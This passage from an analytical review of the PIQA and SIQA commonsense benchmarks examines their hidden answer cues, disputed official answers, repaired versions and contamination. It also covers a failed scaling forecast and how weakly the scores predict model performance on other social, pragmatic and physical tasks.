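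A model that had seen PIQA during training could guess the question correctly by recalling the goal when shown the solutions, without any reasoning, and the audit would count this as a legitimate inference.

### Low baselines and hidden cues

A set may also contain cues even if its answer-only baseline is near chance. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, using altered SNLI sentence pairs.

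They made three copies of every pair, gave each copy a different answer, and replaced the first sentence with that answer, the word "Entailment", "Contradiction" or "Neutral". A model that sees only the second sentence can do no better than chance, since the same sentence appears with all three answers, but a model that sees both can score 100% by reading one word. A test on the first sentence alone would expose this trick, so they built another version with a code word in each sentence, where only the two words together give away the answer.

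Ordinary data contains cues of this kind too. BERT classified 70.1% of SNLI's examples correctly from the second sentence alone. When Feng and colleagues added only the last noun of the first sentence, accuracy rose to 74.6%, and BERT solved about 15% of the examples it had missed. In one of these, the second sentence was "The young boy is crying" and the added noun was "camera". A person could not tell from this whether the two sentences contradict each other, but BERT correctly chose contradiction, probably because people near the word "camera" in the training examples are usually smiling.

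In SIQA's own figures, BERT-large scored 45.5% when it saw only the answer options and 52.7% when it also saw the question but not the context. The 7-point gain cannot come from reasoning about the story, because the model did not see the story. It may come from matching types of question to types of answer. For example, "How would you describe Casey?" calls for a description, which helps to rule out a distractor written as an answer to a question about what Casey did next. A test on the options alone would not detect this cue.

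A baseline also depends on which model is used. Chizhov and colleagues cleaned HellaSwag to make GoldenSwag, and models that saw only the options did worse on the new version. But when Chandak and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter model on the options, it reached 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag. They point out that any one classifier's accuracy shows only the minimum that the options reveal. On SIQA, Gopher's 36.3% is one such minimum, and BERT-large's 45.5% is a higher one.

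Chandak and colleagues prefer to keep the question and hide the options. The model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether it means the same as the official one. On a set of mathematics problems, this check agreed almost perfectly with a rule-based grader, even when the second model was small, while multiple-choice results agreed poorly with that grader. The method needs questions with one clearly identifiable answer, but SIQA and PIQA questions often have several. Alex could mop up or order takeout, and there are many ways to make an outdoor pillow. Comparing each reply with a single official answer would therefore mark some good replies as wrong.

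## Disputed answers, leaked questions and present-day scores

The best published score on PIQA is now slightly above the human score, while published scores on SIQA are still several points below the human score for that benchmark. Some of the gap on SIQA comes from the questions, because people often disagree with the official answers.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The table compares recent scores with the human figures from the original papers. The ten-model averages come from Balepur and colleagues' 2026 audit. Mousavi and colleagues tested GPT-4 and o1 on all 1,954 SIQA development questions. The range for small models comes from *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis family of models. These are base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions.

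| Set | Model | How the model is tested | Accuracy | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base | Five solved examples before each question | 96.0% | 94.9% |
| PIQA | Average of ten models | Writes out its choice | About 91% | 94.9% |
| PIQA | Small open base models | Same prompts and scoring for every model | 76–82% | 94.9% |
| SIQA | Average of ten models | Writes out its choice | About 80% | 86.9% |
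| SIQA | GPT-4 | Sees numbered options, replies with a number | 81% | 86.9% |
| SIQA | o1 | Sees numbered options, replies with a number | 80% | 86.9% |

After the adjustment for chance, the ten models are 91% of the way to human accuracy on PIQA and 87% on SIQA. GPT-4 and o1 are old models, and the strongest models of late 2026 appear to have no published SIQA scores.

The 14-point gap on PIQA between Baidu's base model and the best small one could have several causes. The models differ in size and training text, and the developers may have scored them differently. Scoring alone can have an effect of this size, since Hoffmann and colleagues found a 16-point range for a single model. Leaked questions are another possible cause.

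Researchers still use PIQA to test new models. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses it with three other sets to study how models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, react to changes in single words. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which covers 84 models from 13 developers, lists the multilingual version, *Global PIQA*, among its benchmarks.

### The 2021 forecast of model size

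In 2021, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated how large a language model would have to be to match people on four benchmarks without being trained on them. They took the scores of their six models, from 44 million to 280 billion parameters, and fitted a straight line:

accuracy = *a* + *b* × log(parameters)

They then extended the line until it reached human accuracy. On PIQA, the line fitted to the six published scores rises by about 4.75 points for every tenfold increase in model size. At Gopher's 280 billion parameters it is at 83%, 12 points below the human figure of 95%. Closing that gap would take about 2.5 more tenfold increases, or a model roughly 350 times as large as Gopher.

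| Set | Human accuracy used | Parameters needed, by the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 95% | 1.4 trillion |
| PIQA | 95% | 102 trillion |
| WinoGrande | 94% | More than 2,000 trillion |
| SIQA | 84% | More than a million trillion (10¹⁸) |

On SIQA the line rises by only about 2 points per tenfold increase in parameters. The published scores actually put the crossing point near 10²⁷ parameters, which mainly shows that model size made very little difference. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that training ever-larger models might not reach human accuracy in the near future. They suggested teaching models commonsense explicitly, or training them on images and physical interaction as well as text.

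The forecast was wrong. On PIQA, GPT-4o reached 91.2% in 2024, and Baidu's model has since passed the human figure. On SIQA, the clearest counterexample is Yi 9B, a small model with 9 billion parameters. *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2024) tested nine language models on 115 SIQA questions. Yi 9B got 87.0% right, compared with 89.1% for people on the same questions. With so few questions the margin of error is about 6 points, but the model is about a hundred million times smaller than the forecast required.

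The forecast's arithmetic was correct, but it assumed that only model size would change. All six models were trained on the same collection of text, and each scored the options one at a time by probability. Yi 9B's prompt showed all three options together, after ten solved examples. Showing GPT-3 all the options had already closed most of the gap between its SIQA score and the human score. The amount of training text has also grown. Gopher's came from a collection of about 2 trillion tokens, while Baidu's model was trained on 33.5 trillion.

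Progress has been much slower for small base models. The 7.1-billion-parameter model of 2021 scored 77.4% on PIQA, and the open base models in *Think Twice*, mostly between 4 and 12 billion parameters, scored 76% to 82% in October 2026. If both sets of scores were calculated in a similar way, models of that size gained only a few points in five years.

### A disputed question about Ash

In one SIQA question, Ash has retaken a failed test and redeemed themselves, and the model has to choose whether Ash will feel "relieved", "accomplished" or "proud". All three are reasonable, and the official answer is not the one people rated highest.

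To collect the ratings, Palta and colleagues drew 125 questions at random from SIQA's development set and 125 from CommonsenseQA. They showed people each answer option separately, with the context and question, and asked them to rate it from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Five people rated each option, and nobody rated two options of the same question, so no rater could compare them.

| Option | The five ratings | Average |
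|---|---|---|
| Relieved | 5, 2, 5, 5, 4 | 4.2 |
| Accomplished | 4, 2, 5, 2, 5 | 3.6 |
| Proud | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.8 |

On 28 of the 125 SIQA questions (22.4%), the option with the highest average rating was not the official answer. Palta and colleagues call these questions "plausibly problematic". They read all 28, and the most common problems were ambiguous questions and options that did not fit the question. Among 28 randomly chosen questions where the ratings and the official answer agreed, the vast majority had no obvious fault.

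It doesn't follow that 22% of SIQA's answers are wrong, because averages of five ratings are unstable. If the one person who gave "relieved" a 2 had given it a 5, it would have tied with "proud" at 4.8. Social questions are also hard to rate. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance, was 0.46 for the SIQA ratings and 0.64 for CommonsenseQA.

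Palta and colleagues also asked people to choose the best of the three options, which is closer to how Sap and colleagues set the official answers. Five people voted on each question, and five more voted if no option led by at least two votes. Agreement was better, with an alpha of 0.66, and the new majority matched the official answer on over 87% of questions. By this measure, the official answer is in doubt on at most 13% of SIQA's questions, and some of those are close calls that another group of voters might decide differently.

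Both people and models did much worse on the problematic questions:

| | Problematic questions | Other questions | All 115 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine models | 53.8% | 84.1% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4 | 53.8% | 89.9% | 81.7% |
| Yi 34B | 61.5% | 94.4% | 87.0% |
| People | 71.2% | 94.4% | 89.1% |

The total is 115 because Palta and colleagues used ten of the 125 questions as solved examples for the models. Only 26 of the 115 were problematic, so the figures in the first column are rough. Yi 34B, an open model with 34 billion parameters, did exactly as well as people on the other questions, so its whole deficit came from the problematic ones. For this model, at least, the gap between 87% and 89% is weak evidence about social knowledge.

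Every model can also get a question wrong because two of the options are equally good. Hoffmann and colleagues list one in which Tracy doesn't go home that evening and resists Riley's attacks. The question is what Tracy needs to do before this. The official answer is to find somewhere to go, but another option, making a new plan, fits about as well. All six of their models got the question wrong.

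### Whose common sense the answers record

Palta and colleagues recruited only people in the United States, so their estimate of disagreement applies to one country. They acknowledge that commonsense varies with culture. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, list variation between populations as a known weakness of commonsense labels, and cite a large comparison of people and models by Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026). Mousavi and colleagues found culturally biased assumptions, among other faults, in the question sets they audited. No study appears to have put SIQA's or PIQA's own questions to people in several countries and compared their answers with the official ones. Such a study would probably find more disagreement on SIQA than on PIQA, because the right way to respond to a gift or an insult varies more between places than the way physical objects behave.

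The benchmark papers offer little help in judging whose views the answers represent. Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025), in *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, studied the papers behind 30 popular benchmarks, including SIQA. They chose the benchmarks by citations and by how often the reports on 40 leading or popular models used them. Two people coded each paper with the same questionnaire.

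Half of the benchmarks used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Only 15 papers gave any criteria for choosing the people who wrote or labeled the data, and most gave too little information about who those people were. All but one of the benchmarks were in English only, yet just 12 papers mentioned the language. Only one paper reported steps to represent different social groups fairly. One coder thought SIQA aimed to do this because its makers present it as a test of social intelligence, but Kraft and colleagues found no evidence that the makers intended this.

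When a model's answer differs from the one SIQA's crowd workers chose, the model may lack social knowledge, or its answer may reflect the views of other people. Either way, the answer counts as an error.

### Scores near the ceiling

Wrong official answers lower the score of a model that makes no mistakes. If 10% of the official answers in a two-option set are wrong, a model that always picks the better option is marked wrong on those questions and scores 90%.

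A model that sometimes errs will now and then match a wrong official answer by accident. If *a* is the share of questions on which it picks the better option and *e* is the share of wrong official answers, then on average

score = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

With *e* = 0.1, a model that picks the better option 95% of the time scores 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%. It is 5 points worse than the perfect model, but its score is only 4 points lower. Errors in the answers therefore lower every good model's score and shrink the differences between models. The differences shrink slightly less with three options.

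On questions like the one about Ash, two options may be equally good. If a fifth of SIQA's 1,954 development questions were like this, a perfect model would match the official answer on about half of them and score around 90%. Two equally good models could easily end up a point apart by luck if they broke the ties differently.

The formula can also be used to estimate the share of wrong official answers from a model's score. If a model scores 96.0% on PIQA without copying any errors, at most about 4% of the official answers are wrong, which fits the human score of 94.9%. On SIQA, a new majority disagreed with up to 13% of the official answers, so a model that always sided with the new majority would score about 87%, almost exactly the 86.9% that Sap and colleagues measured for people. A SIQA score well above 87% would not necessarily mean better social judgment, because a model could also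 reach it by learning which of two good answers the original voters preferred.

### The filtered SIQA

Mousavi and colleagues tried to remove the faulty questions. They published their audit as a preprint in 2025 and in revised form in March 2026. Two researchers read all 1,954 development questions under the supervision of a senior colleague and marked 576 as flawed, or 29.5%. The other 1,378 make up the filtered set. The flaws fall into three groups:

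- **Structural (85 questions):** duplicates, repeated options, incomplete text or broken grammar.
- **Semantic (361 questions):** actions assigned to the wrong person, events in an impossible order, or vague questions with several equally good answers.
- **Pragmatic (130 questions):** answers that don't fit how people normally feel or behave, or that are worded unnaturally.

Semantic flaws are the most common, and some resemble the problems Palta and colleagues found. Question-switched distractors make such flaws likely because they sometimes fit the final question too.

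Every model scored higher on the filtered set. The last column below is calculated from the other two, so rounding could shift it by up to 3 points.

| Model | All 1,954 questions | The 1,378 kept | The 576 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 56% | 63% | About 39% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71% | 80% | About 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 79% | About 52% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 90% | About 59% |
| o1 | 80% | 92% | About 51% |

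The flawed questions account for most of the strong models' mistakes, about 63% of GPT-4's and 72% of o1's. GPT-4 scores one point higher than o1 on the full set and two points lower on the filtered set. Neither difference is much larger than the sampling error.

The gains may overstate how many questions were faulty. Mousavi and colleagues used the models' answers to look for flaws, checking questions where a model seemed to be wrong despite sensible reasoning. If this influenced which questions they marked, they would have removed some that are fair but hard for models. They did not report how often two reviewers working separately would mark the same SIQA questions.

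Mousavi and colleagues also write that o1's 92% surpasses human accuracy, but the human figure of 87% comes from the original questions, including the flawed ones. People would surely do better on the filtered set too. In Palta and colleagues' experiment, human accuracy rose from 89.1% on all questions to 94.4% on the undisputed ones.

Mousavi and colleagues had GPT-4o write five new versions of each filtered question, rewording the context, question and options but keeping the meaning, and checked 15% of the versions by hand. The scores of all five models still changed noticeably between versions. A model that relied only on meaning would give the same answer to every version, apart from occasional faults in the rewording.

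### The altered PIQA

The altered version of PIQA changes the wording and keeps every question. Wang and Zhao (2024), in *RUPBench*, a collection of 15 altered reasoning benchmarks, made nine new versions of each of PIQA's 1,838 validation questions, and did the same for SIQA. Gevers and Daelemans describe the result as a paraphrased PIQA, but most of the changes are not paraphrases:

- **Words:** swapping in words that sound the same, adding typos, or replacing letters with numbers and symbols.
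- **Sentence structure:** turning "The dog chased the cat" into "It was the dog that chased the cat" or "What the dog chased was the cat", or making the sentence more complicated.
- **Content:** adding a misleading but irrelevant detail, a web address or social media name, or an empty phrase such as "and true is true".

Ten people reviewed the changes. They rewrote unreadable ones, and a changed question passed only if at least six reviewers approved it. Wang and Zhao then tested seven models on 300 questions from each set, in their original form and in all nine altered forms, with five solved examples in the prompt. They measured the drop in accuracy as a share of the original accuracy.

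On PIQA, no model lost more than 1.2% of its accuracy. GPT-4o lost 0.5%, falling from 91.2% to about 90.7%. On SIQA, GPT-4o lost 8.8% of its accuracy, falling from 80.7% to about 73.6%, and the other six models lost between 3.5% and 8.7%.

The small loss on PIQA could have an explanation other than solid knowledge. Models can answer most PIQA questions without reading the goal, so changes that mostly affected the goal would have little effect on accuracy. Wang and Zhao's descriptions suggest the changes were of this kind, since they say that irrelevant details and web addresses go into the context of a question. On SIQA, the model needs the context to choose between the options, so damage to the context lowers accuracy more.

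Gevers and Daelemans compared 23 open models on both repaired sets and the originals, scoring each option by the average probability of its tokens. The models ranked in mostly the same order after the repairs, and the repaired sets were no better than the originals at predicting performance on other tasks.

### Leaked questions

Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. A model that has memorized an answer can get the question right without reasoning. The makers of SIQA and PIQA withheld the test answers, partly to prevent leaks. But researchers usually report scores on the development questions, whose answers are public, so these scores are still exposed to contamination.

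A model may well also have read the Instructables projects that gave PIQA's writers their ideas. A page about separating eggs with a bottle teaches the model the method, as it would teach a person, but the model can skip the reasoning only if it has read the question with its answer.

Balepur and colleagues use this distinction in their audit, which directly tests both PIQA and SIQA. A program searches the web for each question together with its right answer. GPT-5 then reads the results and judges whether the question appears there, exactly or almost exactly. Pages that contain only the relevant knowledge do not count.

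To check the method, the researchers searched for 229 questions by hand on four search engines. The program agreed with them 71% of the time. When it flagged a question as leaked, it was right 86% of the time, but judging by its published scores, it found only a little over half of the leaked questions. Its counts are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. Across the audit's benchmarks, models tended to be more accurate on leaked questions. In TruthfulQA, 47% of the questions appeared online.

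Finding a question on the web does not prove that a particular model trained on it, because developers can filter their training data, as Gopher's did. They seldom publish it, so outsiders have to rely on disclosures such as OpenAI's about test data in GPT-4's training.

Only a large leak can raise a high score much. If a model would get 90% on PIQA without any leak and has memorized the answers to a share *f* of the validation questions, its score is *f* + (1 − *f*) × 0.90. Reaching 96% requires *f* = 0.6, so more than half of the validation questions would have to be in its training data.

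The flawed SIQA questions offer a rough check on memorization, because a model that had memorized the official answers would score as well on faulty questions as on good ones. GPT-4 and o1 did far worse on the 576 questions that Mousavi and colleagues removed, scoring about 59% and 51%, so neither can have memorized most of SIQA's development answers. They may still have memorized a smaller share. The same check on PIQA would need a list of its faulty questions, and there appears to be no question-by-question audit of its official answers.

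## Whether a high score carries over to other tasks

A model could answer all of SIQA's undisputed questions correctly without having seen any of them before and still be poor at judging what people want in other situations. The degree to which a benchmark score predicts performance on other tasks that should need the same ability is called criterion validity. Researchers first studied it by training a model on one set of questions and checking whether it then did better on another. In August 2026, Gevers and Daelemans tested it directly by comparing how 23 models ranked on SIQA, PIQA and two other benchmarks with how the same models ranked on eight further tasks.

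### Learning from SIQA before another task

Sap and colleagues also used SIQA as practice material. They fine-tuned BERT-large on SIQA, then fine-tuned it again on a smaller set, and compared it with a BERT-large that had trained only on the smaller set. They tested it on three tasks:

- **COPA** gives a short statement and asks which of two options is its more likely cause or effect. It has 500 questions for training and 500 for testing.
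- **The Winograd Schema Challenge** has 273 sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", the model has to work out that "they" means the councilmen.
- **DPR** has 943 pairs of sentences of the same kind, which programs find slightly easier. The Winograd set has no training questions, so the researchers trained on DPR for both.

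| Task | BERT-large alone: best run | After SIQA: best run | BERT-large alone: average | After SIQA: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 80.8% | 83.4% | 75.0% | 80.1% |
| Winograd | 67.0% | 72.5% | 65.5% | 69.6% |
| DPR | 79.4% | 84.0% | 71.2% | 81.7% |

The best runs gained only 13 correct answers on COPA and 15 on the Winograd set. But accuracy rose on all three tasks, and the averages rose by 4 to 10 points. Accuracy on COPA also improved as the researchers used more of SIQA's training questions.

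After training on SWAG, a dataset of similar size, the model reached 76.2% on COPA. Sap and colleagues do not say whether this is a best run or an average, but it is below the matching figure for SIQA in either case. If it is a best run, training on SWAG lowered accuracy, and if it is an average, training on SWAG raised it by about a point. Sap and colleagues concluded that SIQA's social and emotional content mattered as well as its size.

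These gains show that SIQA's training questions can help a model that has few examples of its next task. They give little evidence about whether models that score higher on SIQA also score higher on COPA, because Sap and colleagues compared versions of a single model.

The gains also did not appear with a different model. In *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding*, Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa-large on one of 11 tasks and then separately on each of ten others. Training on SIQA first lowered the score on all ten, by 7.9 points on average. The drop was 3.7 points on COPA and 4.8 on a version of the Winograd set. Training first on any of three similar commonsense sets, CommonsenseQA, Cosmos QA or HellaSwag, raised the average by about 2 points. Pruksachatkun and colleagues called SIQA a surprising exception.

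Failed training runs probably explain part of the drop in scores. Some models never scored above chance, and this happened more often after training on SIQA. On one grammar task, the average score over three runs fell from 95.8 to 33.8, about what one would expect if two of the runs had failed completely. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that SIQA teaches anything harmful, but it does show that training on SIQA doesn't reliably help.

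Training on several benchmarks at once was more dependable. In *UNICORN on RAINBOW*, Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues (2021) trained Google's T5-large model on five of six commonsense benchmarks, which included SIQA and PIQA, before training it on the sixth. Accuracy rose on every benchmark, from 73.8% to 75.5% on SIQA and from 80.2% to 82.2% on PIQA. Training first on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of general language tasks, added less than a point on either SIQA or PIQA. That comparison is not quite fair, because T5's original training had already included both collections.

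Lourie and colleagues also found that a model trained on the six benchmarks at once needed about 5,000 CommonsenseQA questions to match, on CommonsenseQA, a model trained on about 10,000 of those questions alone. The benchmarks evidently have something in common, but it could be the multiple-choice format as much as everyday knowledge.

### Training on one benchmark and testing on another

In all these experiments, the model was trained on the final task before being tested on it. Kejriwal and Shen (2020), in *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?*, skipped that step. They reasoned that a model with common sense should not lose much accuracy when moved between commonsense benchmarks. They fine-tuned a RoBERTa-based system on one of five benchmarks (SIQA, PIQA, HellaSwag, aNLI and CycIC) and tested it on the development questions of all five. CycIC's questions cover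 time, places and everyday objects.

| Trained on | PIQA | SIQA | aNLI | HellaSwag | CycIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tested set itself | 75.6% | 76.9% | 81.9% | 83.5% | 81.1% |
| SIQA | 68.7% | – | 68.8% | 60.4% | 50.8% |
| PIQA | – | 51.0% | 68.0% | 56.4% | 37.1% |
| Chance | 50% | 33% | 50% | 25% | 20% |

Accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount in every case, even when the training set covered a wider range of topics. Models trained on aNLI and HellaSwag scored only 53.1% and 51.5% on SIQA, about the same as the model trained on PIQA.

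Kejriwal and Shen expressed each drop as a share of the original accuracy:

performance loss = (accuracy after training on the same set − accuracy after training on another set) / accuracy after training on the same set

The model trained on SIQA lost 9% on PIQA, while the model trained on PIQA lost 34% on SIQA. Kejriwal and Shen had expected large losses on both because both cover narrow subjects, and they found the low losses on PIQA surprising. Those losses are low partly because their formula doesn't adjust for chance. A model that guessed would lose only 34% on PIQA but 57% on SIQA. After adjusting for chance, the gap is smaller but still large. The SIQA-trained model kept 73% of the possible gain over guessing on PIQA, and the PIQA-trained model kept 41% on SIQA.

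PIQA's solutions also reveal much of the answer without the goal, so a model trained on something else can score fairly well by choosing the more sensible sentence.

Kejriwal and Shen did not report how RoBERTa does with no commonsense training, so it is hard to say how much knowledge carried over. In the 2020 experiment with artificial questions from ATOMIC and ConceptNet, RoBERTa-large without further training scored 67.6% on PIQA and 47.3% on SIQA, which can serve as a rough baseline. Compared with these scores, training on SIQA seems to have added about a point on PIQA, and training on PIQA about 4 points on SIQA. These differences are only approximate because the two experiments used different RoBERTa systems and different ways of choosing an answer.

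The models also agreed less often on SIQA than on PIQA. The SIQA-trained model got 1,503 of the SIQA development questions right. Of these, 297 (20%) were also answered correctly by all four models trained on other sets. On PIQA, the corresponding share was 51%.

Kejriwal and Shen considered whether some sets are harder, or whether a change in the number of options makes the model do worse, but neither explanation fit the pattern of losses. They thought it most plausible that the fine-tuned model had picked up biases in the set it was trained on. In *Exploring Strategies for Generalizable Commonsense Reasoning with Pre-trained Models*, Ma, Ilievski and colleagues (2021) found that fine-tuning teaches a model both the content and the structure of a task, but that the model overfits, or adapts too closely to its training questions, and does worse on answers it has not seen before.

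Gevers and Daelemans cite a later article by Shen and Kejriwal, *An experimental study measuring the generalization of fine‐tuned language representation models* (2023), as evidence that good performance does not necessarily transfer between related benchmarks. Shen concluded in a 2024 thesis summary, *The Generalization and Robustness of Transformer-Based Language Models on Commonsense Reasoning*, that benchmark scores may overestimate how well models handle new problems for which no training questions exist. Shen added that the work had not covered GPT-type models.

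That gap matters now because developers rarely fine-tune current models on SIQA or PIQA before testing them. The scores in recent reports come from general models, so people need to know whether the model with the higher score is also better at other tasks.

### How Gevers and Daelemans compared the models

Gevers and Daelemans tested 23 openly available models from six families: Pythia, OPT, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral. They gave each model SIQA, PIQA, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, along with a repaired version of each, including the filtered SIQA and the altered PIQA. They then gave the same models eight other tasks that depend on unstated knowledge:

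| Area | Task | What the model has to judge | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | False Beliefs | What a character believes | About 192 |
| Social | SARC7 | The type of sarcasm in a remark | About 100 |
| Social | CEI | What a speaker feels | 31 |
| Pragmatic | Presupposition | What a sentence takes for granted | About 201 |
| Pragmatic | Implicature | What a sentence suggests without stating it | About 121 |
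| Pragmatic | Indirect Requests | Whether a remark is really a request | About 64 |
| Physical and events | TimeDial | Times and durations in a conversation | 60 |
| Physical and events | TRIP | How a series of actions changes objects | About 100 |

Pragmatic here means to do with what people convey beyond the literal meaning of their words.

The researchers compared models by rank correlation, which measures how far two rankings agree. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on PIQA and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on TRIP. The differences in rank, *d*, are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. For *n* models, Spearman's rank correlation is

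ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

which here gives 1 − 6 × 4 / (5 × 24) = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

If larger models do better at nearly everything, model rankings on PIQA and TRIP will agree even if the two tests have nothing else in common. Gevers and Daelemans therefore included three control benchmarks that need little commonsense: BLiMP (grammar), parts of MMLU-Redux (algebra, formal logic and college mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). They then calculated partial correlations by estimating how much of each model's rank its size, family and control scores could explain, subtracting that part, and correlating what was left.

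They also tried to predict how models from an unseen family would do. They fitted a simple statistical model to five families, predicted the task scores of the sixth, and repeated this until each family had been left out once. One version of the statistical model used only size and control scores. The others added the average of the four original commonsense benchmarks, of the four repaired ones, or both. The researchers judged the predictions by

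R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average score)

Perfect predictions give 1. A negative value means that predicting the average for every model would have worked better.

### Which tasks the benchmarks predicted

The table shows how well rankings on SIQA and PIQA matched rankings on the other tasks. Gevers and Daelemans used both accuracy and macro-F1, which counts every answer label equally, so a model cannot do well by always choosing the most common label. The macro-F1 figures leave out TimeDial. The last row gives the values expected from unrelated rankings of 23 models.

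| Benchmark | Average correlation: accuracy | Average correlation: macro-F1 | Average change in rank (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 0.379 | 0.206 | 5.65 places |
| PIQA, altered | 0.373 | 0.202 | 5.67 places |
| SIQA | 0.279 | 0.133 | 6.28 places |
| SIQA, filtered | 0.282 | 0.125 | 6.27 places |
| Unrelated rankings | 0 | 0 | 7.65 places |

These relationships are weak. A model's rank on SIQA differed from its rank on another task by about six places on average, only slightly less than the seven or eight expected from a random ordering. The top three models on SIQA and the top three on another task typically had about one model in common. PIQA had the highest average accuracy of all eight benchmarks, and SIQA had the lowest of the four original benchmarks.

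The averages combine tasks with very different correlations. The significant positive correlations were mostly with False Beliefs and TRIP, and with SARC7 when accuracy was the metric. Some of the macro-F1 correlations with Implicature were significantly negative, meaning that models that did better on the commonsense benchmarks tended to do worse on Implicature.

The controls weakened even the positive results. Scores on MMLU-Redux, a test of mathematics and logic, also predicted False Beliefs. No correlation between a commonsense benchmark and another task remained significant after adjustment for model size, family and control scores. A specific link could still exist, since 23 models from six families leave little data to detect one after the adjustment.

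Predictions for unseen families were better on a few tasks. Adding commonsense scores raised R² for accuracy from −0.28 to 0.48 on False Beliefs and from 0.04 to 0.45 on TRIP, with similar gains for macro-F1. On Presupposition, R² was positive by both measures but low, at 0.24 and 0.08. It was positive only for macro-F1 on Implicature and Indirect Requests, and only for accuracy on TimeDial. Predictions for CEI and SARC7 were worse than guessing the average score. These figures come from the best version of the statistical model for each task, so they are probably somewhat too high.

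The predictions and the partial correlations may disagree because only the partial correlations remove differences between model families. Nine of the 23 models belong to the Pythia and OPT families, which date from 2022 and 2023 and were not trained to follow instructions. The other 14 are newer and were trained to do so. A benchmark that mainly separated the older models from the newer ones could therefore help predict any task on which the newer ones do better.

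The predictions also use averages of four benchmarks, so they do not show what SIQA or PIQA contributes alone. One of the strongest individual results was a correlation of 0.88 between WinoGrande and False Beliefs.

#### Social scores and social tasks

If SIQA measured a distinct social ability, it should predict social tasks better than it predicts physical ones, and better than PIQA does. Gevers and Daelemans found that the social benchmark predicted social tasks better than other tasks, but no better than the other commonsense benchmarks did. Benchmarks for physical commonsense and the order of events matched tasks in their own areas somewhat more clearly, though not consistently. With all areas combined, benchmarks predicted tasks from their own area less well than tasks from other areas.

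Despite the benchmarks' "social" and "physical" labels, a developer whose model is strong on SIQA but weak on PIQA has little reason to expect it to be better with people than with objects. This is less surprising given that many of SIQA's questions are not about anyone's state of mind.

Gevers and Daelemans tentatively suggest that False Beliefs and TRIP were easier to predict because they resemble the benchmarks, where the model also picks the option that fits a described situation. The pragmatic tasks depend more on subtle context and the speaker's intent.

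#### Repaired questions

Scores on the repaired SIQA and PIQA predicted scores on the other tasks no better than the originals did; the averages were nearly identical. Removing flawed questions raises scores, but if it raises them for nearly all models, the models' ranking stays much the same and a measure based on ranks changes little.

Only one repair, the paraphrased WinoGrande called WinoWhat, changed the order of the models. Its rankings matched those on False Beliefs much less closely than the original's did (0.35 against 0.88). So the filtered SIQA may be a fairer test of a single model, because it marks fewer good answers wrong, but no better for choosing between models.

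### Small tasks, older models and one way of scoring

Some of the weak correlations may be due to tasks having few questions. CEI has only 31, so sampling alone gives each model's accuracy a margin of error of up to 18 points either way. For TimeDial and Indirect Requests the margin is 12 or 13 points. This noise changes how the models rank and pushes correlations toward zero. It cannot explain all the weak correlations, though, because Presupposition has the most questions of the eight tasks and still had no significant positive correlation with any commonsense benchmark, while TRIP was among the best predicted with about half as many questions.

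The results cover only small and medium-sized models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and none is newer than 2024. PIQA would probably be even less useful for ranking the strongest current models, because their scores are so close together.

Gevers and Daelemans also scored every task by the average log-probability of each option's words. They chose this method because it gives the same result every time and works for all the tasks. But showing a model all the options at once can raise its SIQA score, and if that helps some models more than others, the ranking would change too. People mostly use chatbots for their written answers, and the study did not test whether benchmark scores predict the quality of those answers. All eight tasks are sets of questions about short texts, which is different from helping a person handle a quarrel or fix a shelf.

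The study did not include MCScript2.0, and there appears to be no similar study of it. Its questions about the order of everyday events most resemble TimeDial and TRIP. The four benchmarks together predicted TRIP scores well, but predicted TimeDial scores well only when performance was measured by accuracy. A direct test would need MCScript2.0 scores for a range of recent models.
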